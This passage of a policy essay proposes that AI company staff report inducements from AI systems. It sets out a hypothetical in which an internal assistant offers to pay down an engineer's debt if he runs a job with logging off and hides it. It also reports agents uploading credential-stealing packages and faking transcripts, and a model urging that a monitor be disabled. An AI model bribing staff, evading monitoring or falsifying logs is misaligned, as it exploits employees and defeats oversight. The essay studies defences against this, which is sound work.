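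A second copy of the report should go to someone outside the company. A counterintelligence agency wants to catch the recruiter, but an AI company may make its money from the model that made the offer, and a report could delay a release. Companies do not always tell regulators about incidents. According to LawAI, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but did not report an incident two months earlier, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software packages, including some that attempted to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. A state office such as the one that receives reports under SB 53 could hold the second copy, if the law allowed it to accept reports of events in which nobody was harmed.

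Employees could be required to report within 24 hours, the deadline the US Army already uses, and in any case before doing what the AI system has asked. A telephone call should be enough. Speed matters more than with a human recruiter because an AI system can contact all the other engineers on the same afternoon.

Anyone who reports before helping the model should have full protection, including for whatever the model was using as leverage. If it had threatened to expose an affair, the affair should stay out of the employee's file. A late but complete report should bring a definite reduction in any penalty, as already suggested for human recruitment. The EU has taken a small step in this direction for companies. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the EU's reporting template makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.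 LawAI raises the possibility of a stronger safe harbour like the one in aviation, where people who report are protected from sanctions.

A company could suspend an employee's access to its models for failing to report an inducement and, in repeated or serious cases, dismiss the employee. A criminal penalty would be excessive for someone who ignored a strange message, and it would make employees who had delayed reporting less likely to come forward.

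The company should also run drills in which staff receive fake inducements, and it should tell staff beforehand that the programme exists. The fake offers should come from a scripted account rather than the company's real assistant. Otherwise, the logs will contain fake bribes that investigators later mistake for real ones.

### An engineer in debt

Suppose an engineer named Daniel maintains the software that monitors AI agents at a frontier developer. He owes $18,000 on credit cards and asks the company's internal AI assistant to help him write to his bank. The assistant drafts the letter and explains how hardship plans work, and Daniel does not have to report this help.

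A week later, the assistant raises the subject again while it and Daniel are fixing a fault. It says it can use a freelance account to pay $6,000 towards his debt. In return, it asks him to run a short job on a machine with logging turned off, and suggests that he leave the job out of his notes. Daniel must now report, because the assistant has offered him a personal benefit for something he does at work and asked him to hide it. He does not have to decide whether the assistant can pay or whether the job is harmful.

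Daniel calls the company's security officer that afternoon. She saves the conversation, restricts the assistant's access and searches for similar offers to other staff. She also checks what the assistant had been reading, since an intruder may have planted instructions in a document that caused this behavior. If so, the recruiter is a person, and the company should call the FBI. She gives Daniel the number of a debt counsellor and keeps the debt out of his personnel record.

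The simple earlier model of a loyal target shows why logs matter so much to this duty. As before, the numbers are invented and the nuisance of making one report counts as 1. Suppose the penalty for silence is only 5, about as unpleasant as a tedious training course. Reviewers who search the company's logs find half of all such offers, but only 2 percent of those that arrive on a private account. If Daniel has already done the favour, the penalty rises by another 5.

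| Daniel's position | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer in a logged work system | 1 | 2.5 | Report |
| Same offer on a private account | 1 | 0.1 | Stay silent |
| Logged offer, favour done, no leniency | 6 | 5 | Stay silent |
| Logged offer, favour done, half the extra penalty waived | 3.5 | 5 | Report |

In the earlier example with a human recruiter, waiving half the extra penalty was not enough to persuade someone who had taken a fee to report it. Here it is enough, because staying silent is much riskier. A mild sanction can also be enough. With a penalty of 5, the reviewers need to find only one in five employees who stay silent.

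Drills can achieve much of the same effect on private accounts, provided employees have agreed to receive them there. Real offers from AI systems are presumably very rare, so nearly all the offers an employee sees could be drills. If nine in ten are drills, Daniel loses about 4.5 on average by staying silent and does better to report. The drawback is that staff may come to treat every offer as a drill, while the security officer must still treat each one as possibly real.

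### Where AI systems differ from spies

When Kevin Mallory told the FBI only part of the truth about his Chinese contacts, investigators found the rest only because his phone displayed messages that he had not expected them to see. An AI company can usually read both sides of a conversation on its own systems, even if nobody confesses. It can also rerun the model from the moment before the offer, which no counterintelligence agency can do with a human recruiter. If the model makes a similar offer in 30 of 1,000 repeats, Daniel's report has uncovered a fault in the model. If it never does, the offer may have been a rare accident, or the repeats may not have fully reproduced the original conditions.

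One report about an AI system can protect far more people than one report about a spy. Copies of the same model share the same weights, so whatever led one copy to bribe Daniel may lead another to bribe an engineer at a customer's office. The developer can retrain or withdraw all of the copies it runs, whereas arresting one intelligence officer leaves the officer's colleagues in place.

Logs are not always reliable, however. According to LawAI, some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident faked their own transcripts. A company that relies on logs needs to keep them where the model cannot write, and an employee's own copy of the conversation becomes more valuable if it differs from the company's.

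Some conversations with AI systems leave no record that the employer can use. An engineer can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on a computer at home. If he talks to another company's chatbot from a personal account, that company may hold the log, but his employer cannot see it. In both cases the employer relies almost entirely on the engineer to report an inducement, as it does when a stranger approaches him on LinkedIn.

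Even a low reporting rate is likely to expose an attempt to recruit dozens of people. A human recruiter can reduce the damage from one report by telling each target a different story, but this takes time, whereas an AI system can write dozens of different stories in a minute. A company's logs may still link these stories to the same model, but investigators outside the company may see only odd incidents that seem unrelated.

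A careful AI system would approach only the person least likely to report it. An assistant that has worked with a team for a year may have stored details about who is in debt, who resents the managers and who ignores security notices, and can use them to choose an engineer. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest removing personal details from a model's memory so that it cannot build such a profile. This would protect Daniel better than the reporting duty, because the assistant would no longer have a record of his debt when it asked for the favour.

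Persuasion is harder to cover with a reporting rule. An engineer whom nobody has paid or threatened may come to believe, after months of conversation, that a model can suffer and that its restrictions are cruel. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that such a person could argue for the model in good faith. They also imagine a model used for safety research that answers doubts about disabling a monitor with "Every day we delay could mean preventable suffering". A researcher who accepts the argument would see nothing to report, because colleagues often give each other reasons to hurry.

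If this person then copies the weights without being asked, he resembles a volunteer spy, and the duty does not apply unless the model asks him to keep something secret. By then he may want to keep it secret. A company therefore needs other protections, above all a rule that two people must approve any copying of weights or any change to monitoring. It could also ask staff who decide on a model's retirement to declare a strong attachment to it, as they would a financial interest, and let someone else decide. That would work for people who know they are attached and are willing to admit it.

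### Privacy, speech and too many reports

People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and money, and a report about an offer may reveal all of this to an employer. The duty should therefore cover only the offer, threat or request and the few messages needed to understand it, and the employee should be free to remove the rest. Checking for unreported offers is more intrusive than receiving reports, because it requires searching everybody's conversations. A company could have software look for offers and show a reviewer only the flagged passages. The software should be simple, or at least separate from the model it checks, in case the two cooperate. Many employees will still dislike the searches, and they will have a good argument against them if the company also looks for anything else.

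Private accounts need a stricter limit on inspection. Employees should have to report a triggering message wherever it arrives, but the employer should have no right to search a home computer for one. This makes the duty harder to enforce on private accounts, where there are also the fewest logs to support it. Stronger enforcement would mean monitoring engineers at home, which few would accept and which would probably drive away some of the company's best staff.

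A second worry is that the duty could be used to police opinions about AI. Some employees of AI companies believe that models may deserve moral consideration, and a rule against being persuaded by a model would in effect forbid them to say so. The draft does not require anyone to report an argument, however persuasive, unless it comes with an offer, a threat or a request for secrecy. In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government but not private employers, so a duty in a company's contracts would raise fewer legal problems than one imposed by Congress. A legal duty would have to stay close to those three events to have a good chance of surviving a challenge.

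Employees must also remain free to criticise the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a 2024 open letter in which current and former staff of frontier AI companies called for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A company could misuse a reporting duty by insisting that an engineer who has reported a concern to the security officer must then keep quiet. The rule should state that an internal report never limits anyone's right to go to a regulator.

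The third objection is that the security office would receive too many reports to handle. Models produce threats and bribes in fiction, jokes and role-play, and genuine attempts are so rare that most reports would be false alarms. The narrow trigger keeps the number manageable. Suppose 3,000 covered staff each have 40 exchanges a day with AI systems. A rule based on contact would produce 120,000 reports a day. If staff reported only exchanges that seemed to contain a reportable offer, threat or request, and one in 20,000 did, there would be six reports a day, which would take an hour and a half to read at 15 minutes each.

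Those figures are guesses, and a new model that tends to produce melodramatic output could quickly multiply them. But a false alarm about an AI system does less harm than one about a person. An engineer whom a colleague wrongly reports may wait months for a decision on her clearance, whereas an operator can suspend a model for an afternoon, test it and return it to service, which mainly delays whoever was using it.
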